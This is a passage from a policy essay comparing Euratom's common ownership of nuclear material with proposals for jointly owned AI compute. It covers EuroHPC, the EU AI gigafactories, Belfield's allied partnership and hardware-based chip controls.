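Once a high-end machine has run for five years, the Governing Board can transfer it to the hosting entity, sell it to someone else or scrap it. A hosting entity that takes over the machine pays the Joint Undertaking its remaining value. If the machine is scrapped, the Joint Undertaking and the hosting entity split the cost equally. Common ownership therefore covers a supercomputer's most valuable years and usually ends before the machine stops working.

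According to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026), its German machine, JUPITER, was among the ten most powerful in the world in November 2026, and a second machine of the same class, Alice Recoque, is due in 2027. The ranking includes only machines whose owners submit results, and most companies do not submit their AI clusters, so public machines rank higher than they would if all machines were counted. In January 2026, the Council of the European Union described the best of the EU's "AI factories", the EU's name for its supercomputers equipped for AI, as suited mainly to middle-range models.

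### The gigafactories: part-owner or customer?

The 2026 regulation is meant to close that gap. It defines an AI gigafactory as a site that can handle very large models from development to everyday use. The Council expected each gigafactory to need at least three to four times as many advanced chips as the most powerful AI factory.

Public money covers a smaller share of the cost here than it does for the supercomputers. The Union pays up to 17 per cent of the capital cost of the computing equipment, and the participating states must at least match its contribution. The consortium pays the rest and all the running costs. If the equipment cost €3 billion, the Union could pay €510 million and the states another €510 million, leaving €1.98 billion for the consortium.

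The Union can contribute in either of two ways:

- It can invest in the equipment. The Joint Undertaking then owns the corresponding part for at least five years.
- It can promise to buy computing time of the same value, also for at least five years. The Joint Undertaking then owns none of the equipment.

In both cases, the Union and the states get computing time in proportion to what they pay. If the consortium later takes over the Joint Undertaking's part, it gives computing time in return rather than cash. The consortium also pays to scrap the equipment.

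The second option seems to be the one in use. The Portugal Brief's *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid* (2026) reports that Portugal would put up to €200 million into computing time at a site in Sines, and that EuroHPC would match it. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), a critical commentary, describes the public money as "guaranteed demand". It quotes a Commission estimate of at least €4–5 billion for each gigafactory, so the two public contributions at Sines would equal at most a tenth of the cost. On these terms, the EU would be a large customer with special rights rather than an owner.

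Those special rights do not depend on title. Each gigafactory must have a public governance body, made up of the Commission and the states that are paying. The consortium runs the site, but needs this body's approval before it

- gives access to foreign users who might raise security concerns,
- changes its ultimate owner, moves critical equipment out of the EU or makes major financial changes, or
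- significantly changes the gigafactory's strategic purpose.

The company or body that signs for the consortium must have its headquarters in the EU and be under European control. The rules restrict foreign partners, but their countries can sign cooperation agreements that let their companies join a consortium and use the site. Chip suppliers may also join, subject to safeguards against conflicts of interest. The Joint Undertaking can negotiate framework contracts for scarce components such as AI processors, and consortia can choose whether to use these contracts.

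The Governing Board's voting rules protect the Union as the largest public funder. The Union has half the votes when the board selects gigafactories or decides how to use the Union's computing time. These decisions need its support and that of at least 55 per cent of the participating member states, representing 65 per cent of their population. Decisions concerning a gigafactory's public governance body need 75 per cent of all votes. States vote on these in proportion to what they have committed to that site, so a state that has committed nothing has no vote.

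The EU opened the tender for seven sites on 30 July 2026, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories* puts the hoped-for total at more than €10 billion of public money and another €20 billion from private investors. The public share is about a third, which matches the formula of two 17 per cent contributions. But Stan counts only about €1 billion as committed.

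By late October nobody had bid. Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reports that the EU then moved the deadline from 12 November to 3 December. The absence of bids is weak evidence of a lack of interest, because consortia raising billions of euros have good reason to submit late, and an earlier call for expressions of interest had attracted many companies. It does suggest that the bids were hard to prepare. The head of the Luso-German Chamber of Commerce told the Portuguese press that German investors' concern was bureaucracy.

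### Belfield's allied project

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, wrote his proposal in September 2024 and posted it online in July 2025. It has four institutions, each using access to advanced chips as an incentive to take part. The first is national regulation of frontier training. The second is an International AI Agency, which would check that countries apply such rules properly and promote research and the sharing of benefits. The third, a Secure Chips Agreement, would stop countries from importing the best chips unless the agency had certified their rules.

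The fourth, a "US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership", would involve shared ownership. The United States would join with allies such as Britain, the Netherlands, France, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia to buy chips, build a cluster and train a frontier model. Companies would contribute money and expertise. The current generation of chips would already have buyers, so the partners would commit in advance to buying the next one. If the pilot went well, they would repeat the process with a larger cluster every year or two. Private and national projects might eventually merge into the partnership, and chipmakers might sell their best chips to it first, or only to it.

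After training, the partners could sell or transfer the chips to licensed companies and public bodies in the member countries. They could keep the model at the central site and let users reach it over the internet, or give copies to the licensed bodies. Belfield compares giving out copies to an enrichment plant shipping reactor fuel to power stations. The agency would monitor the licensed bodies to prevent them from copying the model further or making it dangerous.

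The allies would share the costs, but the US government would probably make the decisions after informing or consulting them. Belfield considers unanimity, one vote per country, and votes weighted by contribution as in the International Monetary Fund. He rejects all three as likely to produce gridlock or leave the United States outvoted. The clusters would be on American territory, guarded by American security services.

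He prefers the comparison with the F-35 fighter programme. The United States leads it, and its partners get technology, contracts and aircraft according to how much they pay. He admits the programme is notorious for delays and cost overruns.

Belfield ranks this project against one run by companies and one run by a single government. He puts it first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding a race and resistance to misuse, second for security, and last for feasibility. These rankings are his own judgements, and the one for legitimacy is open to question because he bases it on the participation of several democratic governments, which would have no vote.

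Belfield expects the allies to have influence because they could leave, and because American companies need Dutch machines, Taiwanese factories and other countries' energy and researchers. That would put the allies in a strong position before construction, but an ally that withdrew afterwards would presumably leave its share of the chips in the United States. He also doubts that the allies could credibly threaten to build a rival project, since Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on American protection.

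The later stages of the chips agreement call for monitoring features inside the chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that such features would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take four more years before enough chips have them. Counting from the survey's publication in April 2026, that means late 2031 at the earliest and perhaps 2034. Ansari describes proposals of this kind as still conceptual or in early negotiation.

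### A CERN or an Intelsat for AI

CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is the most popular model for sharing expensive equipment. CERN owns its accelerators, and its member states pay roughly in line with national income and have one vote each on its council. Belfield likes the way CERN grew one machine at a time, so governments never had to commit to everything at once. But he thinks the comparison doesn't hold for security. CERN does no military work and has welcomed scientists from rival powers, whereas frontier AI has obvious military uses and its models are worth stealing.

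According to Belfield, the European Commission was reportedly considering in 2024 spending €100 billion on AI research over five to seven years, inspired by CERN. People have since used the phrase "CERN for AI" for quite different plans. In January 2025 the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, published a blueprint for a central research institution with its own computing power, open to partners outside the EU. A month later the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, used the phrase for the gigafactories, which companies will mostly own and run. In November 2025 the Commission also began RAISE, a pilot scheme that pools computing time, data and funding for scientists who use AI. Its purpose is closer to CERN's, but it has no large machine of its own.

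Intelsat offers a more commercial model. Eleven countries founded it in 1964 to own and operate communications satellites. The American member, a private company called Comsat, began with 61 per cent of the investment and the votes, and also managed the system. Under permanent rules in force from 1973, a member's share depended on how much it used the satellites:

member's share = member's use / total use

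Members paid for new satellites and divided the revenue according to these shares. They also voted in proportion to their shares, but no member could cast more than 40 per cent of the votes. The United States therefore gave up its majority as other countries' traffic grew. Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

Belfield mentions Intelsat only in passing. William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, of the research organisation Forethought, made a fuller case for it as a model in 2025. They argue that advanced AI will have mainly commercial uses, so Intelsat, which sold a service, is a better guide than a physics laboratory or the wartime project that built the atomic bomb. They also think the United States gained more from sharing Intelsat than it would have from acting alone.

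Weighted shares could suit AI compute, because computing time is as easy to measure and sell as telephone circuits. Finding a location would be harder. Intelsat's satellites were in orbit, and its members generally had their own ground stations, so no government could seize the system by sending in the police. A data centre has to be in some country, and shares alone would not stop that country from taking control of it.

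### Which nuclear models do the authors use?

None of these designs is modelled on Euratom. Belfield bases his inspection agency on the IAEA, his chips agreement on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and his jointly owned project on CERN, the F-35 and Intelsat. The European Commission also runs Euratom, but the gigafactory regulation is based on the EU's general treaty and mentions Euratom only when citing the title of the EU's financial rules.

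The wider literature has a similar gap. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The IAEA is an especially common model, and CERN and the Non-Proliferation Treaty also feature. Several authors discuss the Baruch Plan of 1946, which the Soviet Union rejected. It would have given an international body control of nuclear raw materials and a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear work. One group of authors wants to revive the report behind that plan as a precedent for international control of AI.

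Euratom does not appear in Hatz's account, although some of the 43 works may mention it. A likely reason is that most of these authors are looking for a worldwide system that could include rivals such as China, and Euratom is regional. Its regional scope matters much less for a project among allies.

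## Which parts of Euratom's experience apply to AI compute?

Allies who want to share AI compute could usefully copy Euratom's joint agreements with suppliers, its contract rules and its inspections. They would gain little from copying its legal ownership of nuclear material. That ownership gave Euratom weak control over uranium and plutonium, and shared ownership of chips would give allies even weaker control. Chips lose most of their value within a few years, people can use them from another continent, and anyone who gets hold of a model trained on them can copy it.

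### How chips differ from fissile material

Advanced chips and fissile material have much in common, though their differences matter more for ownership. Both are expensive and countable, have civil and military uses, and come from few suppliers. Chips come from even fewer. According to Belfield, each good that nuclear exporters jointly control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three.

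| | Enriched uranium and plutonium | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Ageing | Still usable after decades in store | Newer chips soon do the same work for less |
| Where the user has to be | At the reactor or weapons plant | Anywhere with a network connection |
| What inspectors can count | Kilograms, which have to add up | Chips, but not the work they have done |
| Detection at a border | Radiation can reveal them | They emit nothing distinctive |
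| What they produce | Plutonium, which is only ever in one place | Model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which fit on a disk |

Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites a Stanford estimate that AI hardware costs fall by about 30 per cent a year. If the value of a chip falls at the same rate, then

value after n years = purchase price × 0.7ⁿ

and about 17 per cent is left after five years. Shortages can keep old chips valuable for longer, so this is only a rough guide.

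Accounting is also harder. Nuclear inspectors rely on a simple balance:

missing material = opening stock + receipts + production − shipments − consumption − closing stock

The difference between a site's recorded and measured uranium should be close to zero, because uranium atoms do not vanish without a nuclear reaction. Inspectors can count chips in the same way, but a count would not reveal unrecorded use, because computing time leaves no material to measure. A site with 100,000 chips supplies 876 million chip-hours a year. In training, an Nvidia H100, now an old model, performs roughly 400 trillion operations a second. If the site's chips ran at that speed and the operator left 5 per cent of the chip-hours out of its logs, the missing time would amount to about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, three times the figure Belfield gives for training GPT-4.

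### Is the nuclear comparison worth making?

Many critics, whose objections Hatz collects, think these differences make nuclear history a poor guide. They argue that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. Software is harder to detect than uranium, and it changes faster than institutions can. Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments controlled nuclear technology from the start. There is also no agreement on the dangers of AI like the agreement on nuclear dangers that followed Hiroshima.

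Hatz replies that comparing two quite different technologies can still be useful, because it can help people define concepts precisely, avoid approaches that failed, and discuss ambitious proposals more easily. Finding that a nuclear policy would not work for AI also counts as a result. This is a fair reason to study the history, but not to copy any particular institution.

Some objections to comparing AI with nuclear technology are weaker for Euratom than for the atomic bomb. Euratom dealt with a commercial industry in which private companies bought fuel and sold electricity, and its six founders disagreed about many issues. The comparison here is mainly about how governments divide ownership, use and supply among themselves. A better objection is that Euratom is a single case, so we can't know how it would have developed without its treaty's chapter on ownership. Euratom also partly failed.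 *Rethinking Nuclear Integration*, a business history paper, starts from the fact that Euratom did not build the strong common industry that was its main goal.

The most serious objection is that training may not need to happen at one site. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the numbers in a model) on chips spread across continents, using ordinary internet connections. The leading models are much larger, and it is unclear whether this method can work at their scale. If it can, shared ownership of one big site will matter much less, and Belfield accepts that his own proposals would lose much of their point.

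### Does title give control over use?

Euratom's title to its uranium and plutonium has never given the Community control over how they are used. Allies who owned chips together might expect that kind of control over what runs on them.

Chips are easier to control than nuclear fuel in one respect. A reactor can run for a year or more on the fuel already inside it, but a data centre needs electricity, cooling and valid logins all the time. Whoever controls these can stop a training run within seconds, without moving any dangerous material. That power lies with the operator, or with the government that can send police to the site, and neither needs to own the chips. Joint title would not give allies the same control, so they would have to write it into the access rules and keep some of the keys themselves.

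### Does title outlast changes in technology?

The 1957 argument that legal ownership would outlast changes in technology was half right. After European enrichers replaced diffusion with centrifuges, the Community still owned the uranium they enriched for European users, because the treaty defines enriched uranium by its composition, not by how it is produced.

A definition of advanced chips would go out of date much sooner than Euratom's definition of fissile materials. Ansari reports that the computing used to train leading models has doubled about every six months. A threshold that covered only the best chips this year might cover ordinary ones a few years later, so the partners would have to keep raising it. Euratom's Council can add new fissile materials by qualified majority, and a chip partnership would need a procedure at least as easy for updating its threshold.

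Even a well-maintained definition would miss some of what matters, because a developer could train a large model on the partnership's chips and then use its answers to train a smaller one elsewhere, a method called distillation. The partnership would still own the chips, but the ability it cared about would have moved to machines it did not own. Of the five claims for common ownership, this one seems to me the weakest for AI.

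### Does a single purchasing channel reveal who has what?

The Supply Agency sees most uranium purchases in advance, though it missed France's unauthorised deals of the 1960s. A purchasing agency for chips would start from a stronger position because one company, TSMC, made over 90 per cent of the world's advanced semiconductors as of 2023, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

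Yet buyers have evaded controls even there. According to CSIS, the Chinese company Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million TSMC chips through front companies. Gomes cites an American case in which smugglers moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about eight months. Mollman (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* that on 3 December 2026 Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told senators he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. Allies would have less reason to cheat one another, so evasion would probably be a smaller problem in a partnership.

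Renting is a bigger gap, because a developer can train a model without buying any chips. The Supply Agency has a similar gap, because it does not sign enrichment contracts. A chip partnership should therefore register large cloud contracts as well as purchases. With that addition, the purchasing channel is the part of Euratom most worth copying, and it does not depend on legal ownership.

### Does one owner get better terms from a dominant supplier?

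Euratom got good terms from the United States in large part because Europe had its own enrichment plants. Europe has no such alternative for chips. "Today, there is no equivalent in Europe," Timothée Lacroix, co-founder of the French AI company Mistral, says in Gerut (2026), *Getting control where we can*.

The supplier's home government also has priority over foreign buyers. In his written testimony to the Senate, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang argued that America should always get the most advanced chips first, and more of them than any other country. Nvidia says it supports early access for allied customers, so a joint buyer might get chips sooner, but probably not before American customers.

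*How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe's AI Strategy* (Ward-Jackson and McBride, 2026) argues that Europe needs "AI latency" rather than AI sovereignty. In nuclear strategy, latency means being able to build a weapon fairly quickly without having one. Euratom's experience supports the general idea that a credible alternative improves a buyer's terms. In bargaining over chips, the allies' best asset is the Dutch and Taiwanese part of the supply chain. A group that included those countries could bargain effectively even if each member owned its own chips.

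### Does common ownership protect weaker members?

The Euratom treaty provides for equal access to nuclear materials, but a state that persistently neglects promising uranium deposits can lose its right of equal access to other sources in the Community (Article 70, *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community*). The treaty's rule for sharing out a shortage has rarely been used.

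The rule that divides supplies in proportion to orders might apply to AI chips from the first day, but it rewards users who exaggerate their needs. If three laboratories each order 50,000 chips and only 100,000 are available, each gets about 33,000. If one orders 100,000 instead, it gets 50,000 and the others get 25,000 each. The treaty lets the Agency ask for advance payments, which would discourage exaggeration but also favour the richest users.

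Dividing compute by contribution avoids inflated orders, but it gives poor members little. Internet Policy Review's *The AI Gigafactory* predicts that private partners will get most of the computing time at the EU's planned sites because they pay most of the cost. Weaker members would be safer with a reserved share and a court that can enforce it, neither of which common title provides.

### Who would own the trained models?

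Euratom gave the Community ownership of the plutonium that reactors make but left the producer free to use it. An AI partnership could adopt the same rule. The partners would own every model trained on their chips, and the developer would be free to use it.

The rule would work badly for models. Unlike plutonium, a model can be copied, and copying a one-terabyte model over a 10-gigabit connection takes about 13 minutes. Adapting the copy to a new purpose typically takes less than 1 per cent of the computing that went into the original, according to Ansari, so a user could soon have a different model trained partly on private chips. Euratom can divide plutonium between suppliers in proportion to the fuel they supplied, but nobody can measure what share of a new model came from an old one.

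The treaty's rules on knowledge are a better precedent. They are separate from its rules on materials and cover patents, licences and secrecy. A member state can require the Commission to grant it a licence for its own needs, even when the information has a security grading. If a company's secret patent application leaks after reaching the Commission, the Community must compensate for the damage. Partners in an AI project could similarly give each ally a right to use the models, set rules on who may see the weights, and agree on compensation for theft.

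The partners would also have to decide where to keep the model's weights. If the only copy is at the common site, a host that leaves the partnership keeps the model as well as the chips, and the model may be worth more than the chips.

### 100,000 chips in one country

Suppose three allies buy 100,000 chips at $30,000 each, for $3 billion in total. The host pays 50 per cent, Ally B 30 per cent and Ally C 20 per cent. The site would have four times as many chips as the largest EU AI factories, which have up to 25,000 each, according to CEPS's *EU Plans for AI (Giga)Factories* (2025). The allies could choose among three arrangements.

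| | Euratom-style title | EuroHPC-style title | National ownership with inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the chips? | A common body | A common body | Each ally owns those it paid for |
| Who can train what? | The host's operator, anything lawful that it declares | Each ally, within its share of time and the access rules | Each ally, anything lawful on its own chips |
| Who can stop a run? | The operator, or the common body as a penalty for a breach | The operator, on the common body's instructions | Each owner, on its own chips |
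| What would a defence exemption remove? | Inspection and common title | Inspection, but not title or the other allies' time | Inspection only |
| What happens if the host leaves? | The operator gets title | The common body has a claim to the machine or its value | B and C still own chips in the host's territory |

**Euratom-style title** suits this case badly. A utility that holds Euratom's uranium has normally paid for it, but the host's operator would have an unlimited right to use chips for which B and C had paid half the cost. B and C would need a separate contract to get any computing time. The common body would also find it hard to stop a run. It could order the operator to surrender the chips, but under Article 83 an appeal would suspend the order unless the court decided otherwise, and a 100-day run might finish before the appeal was settled. It could also put the operator under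 an outside administrator, but only one the host had agreed to.

The defence exemption would make this worse. The host could assign 40,000 chips to its armed forces without asking anyone, and the common body would lose title and access to them. If the host returned the chips six months later, inspectors would find the right number but could not tell from the count what had run on them.

**EuroHPC-style title** gives B and C a definite amount of computing time. C's 20 per cent comes to about 175 million chip-hours a year, enough on the earlier assumptions for a training run about twelve times the size of GPT-4's. C could use 20,000 chips all year or all 100,000 for 73 days. The contract should specify which arrangement applies, because a developer may not want to wait a year for a model. It should also deduct time spent on military work from the share of the party doing that work.

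If the host left after two years, the chips would be worth about $1.47 billion, assuming a 30 per cent annual decline in value, and B and C could claim half, or $735 million. If the dispute then spent three years in court, their half would fall to $252 million, and the host would have been using the machine throughout. Fixing a buy-out price in advance and depositing money outside the host country would remove much of the incentive to delay.

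**National ownership with inspection** is the simplest arrangement. B and C would have ordinary property rights, which a foreign court is more likely to recognise than an unusual shared title. But C could use only 20,000 chips at once unless it traded time with the others, and inspectors could report a forbidden run but not stop it.

Under all three arrangements, the host can cut off the power or keep the other allies out. EuroHPC's rules on computing time, combined with regular inspection, would probably serve B and C best. B and C would be safer still if some of the chips were in their own countries, although splitting the chips between sites could slow the largest runs.

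### What can the hardware enforce?

Special hardware might give B and C a veto that ownership does not. Ansari rates 20 ways of monitoring or controlling chips by how close they are to being usable, and the ones most relevant to this example are at very different stages.

| Mechanism | What it would do for B and C | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections, operators' records and power meters | Count chips and help to reveal large undeclared runs | Usable now |
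| Location checks | Show whether chips have left the region | Near-term |
| Tamper-resistant meters on chips | Show how much computing each ally has used | Needs research and development |
| Licences that expire unless renewed | Disable chips after a seizure | Needs research and development |
| Approval of each large run by several governments | Give each ally a veto | Speculative, with no prototype |

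Location checks are the most advanced of the new methods. A trusted server sends the chip a coded question and times the answer. Since no signal travels faster than light,

maximum distance = speed of light × reply time / 2

If a chip replies to a server within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide system would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports that engineers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia H100s.

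Nvidia already has a tool, Fleet Intelligence, that verifies the identity and location of its products. In December 2026, Nvidia announced that some cloud companies outside the United States would have to use it so that the US Commerce Department could audit them, as IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports. Nvidia can impose this condition on chips it has already sold, much as Canada's conditions still apply to its uranium after it is sold.

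Congress is considering adding a wider requirement, the Chip Security Act, to the annual defence bill. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes a March 2026 version that would require exported chips to have some security mechanism within a year of the law's enactment. The Commerce Department could decide that periodic inspections meet this requirement. Rehman objects that an operator who knows when inspectors are coming can move the evidence, which is why nuclear inspectors also make surprise visits.

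The industry disagrees about whether tracking would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that location checks would be unreliable on a large scale and could give attackers a new way in. Nvidia's tool suggests that tracking is feasible when cloud companies cooperate, but it is less certain how well it would work against determined smugglers.

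None of this would help B and C much if the host seized the site, because the chips would still be where they were supposed to be. The bill would not give them a way to disable the chips either. Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act*, which defends the bill, quotes a clause under which the bill does not require a kill switch or any mechanism that disables chips outside a permitted area.

An expiring licence would be more useful. Ansari describes a design in which a chip drops to 1 per cent of its performance when its licence runs out. If the host seized 100,000 of these chips, they would do the work of only 1,000 once their licences expired. But if the American government or Nvidia issued the licences, all three allies would depend on it. Requiring several governments to approve each licence would solve this, but engineers have not worked out who would hold the keys or what would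 happen if one government did not respond.

The host might also try to break the controls. Ansari thinks a state with good laboratories could defeat them on individual chips but would struggle to do so on thousands, and suggests aiming for hardware that at least shows signs of tampering. Such hardware would help B and C prove a breach, but it would not get their computing time back. For now, their best protection is probably to keep control of something the host will need later, such as its next generation of chips.
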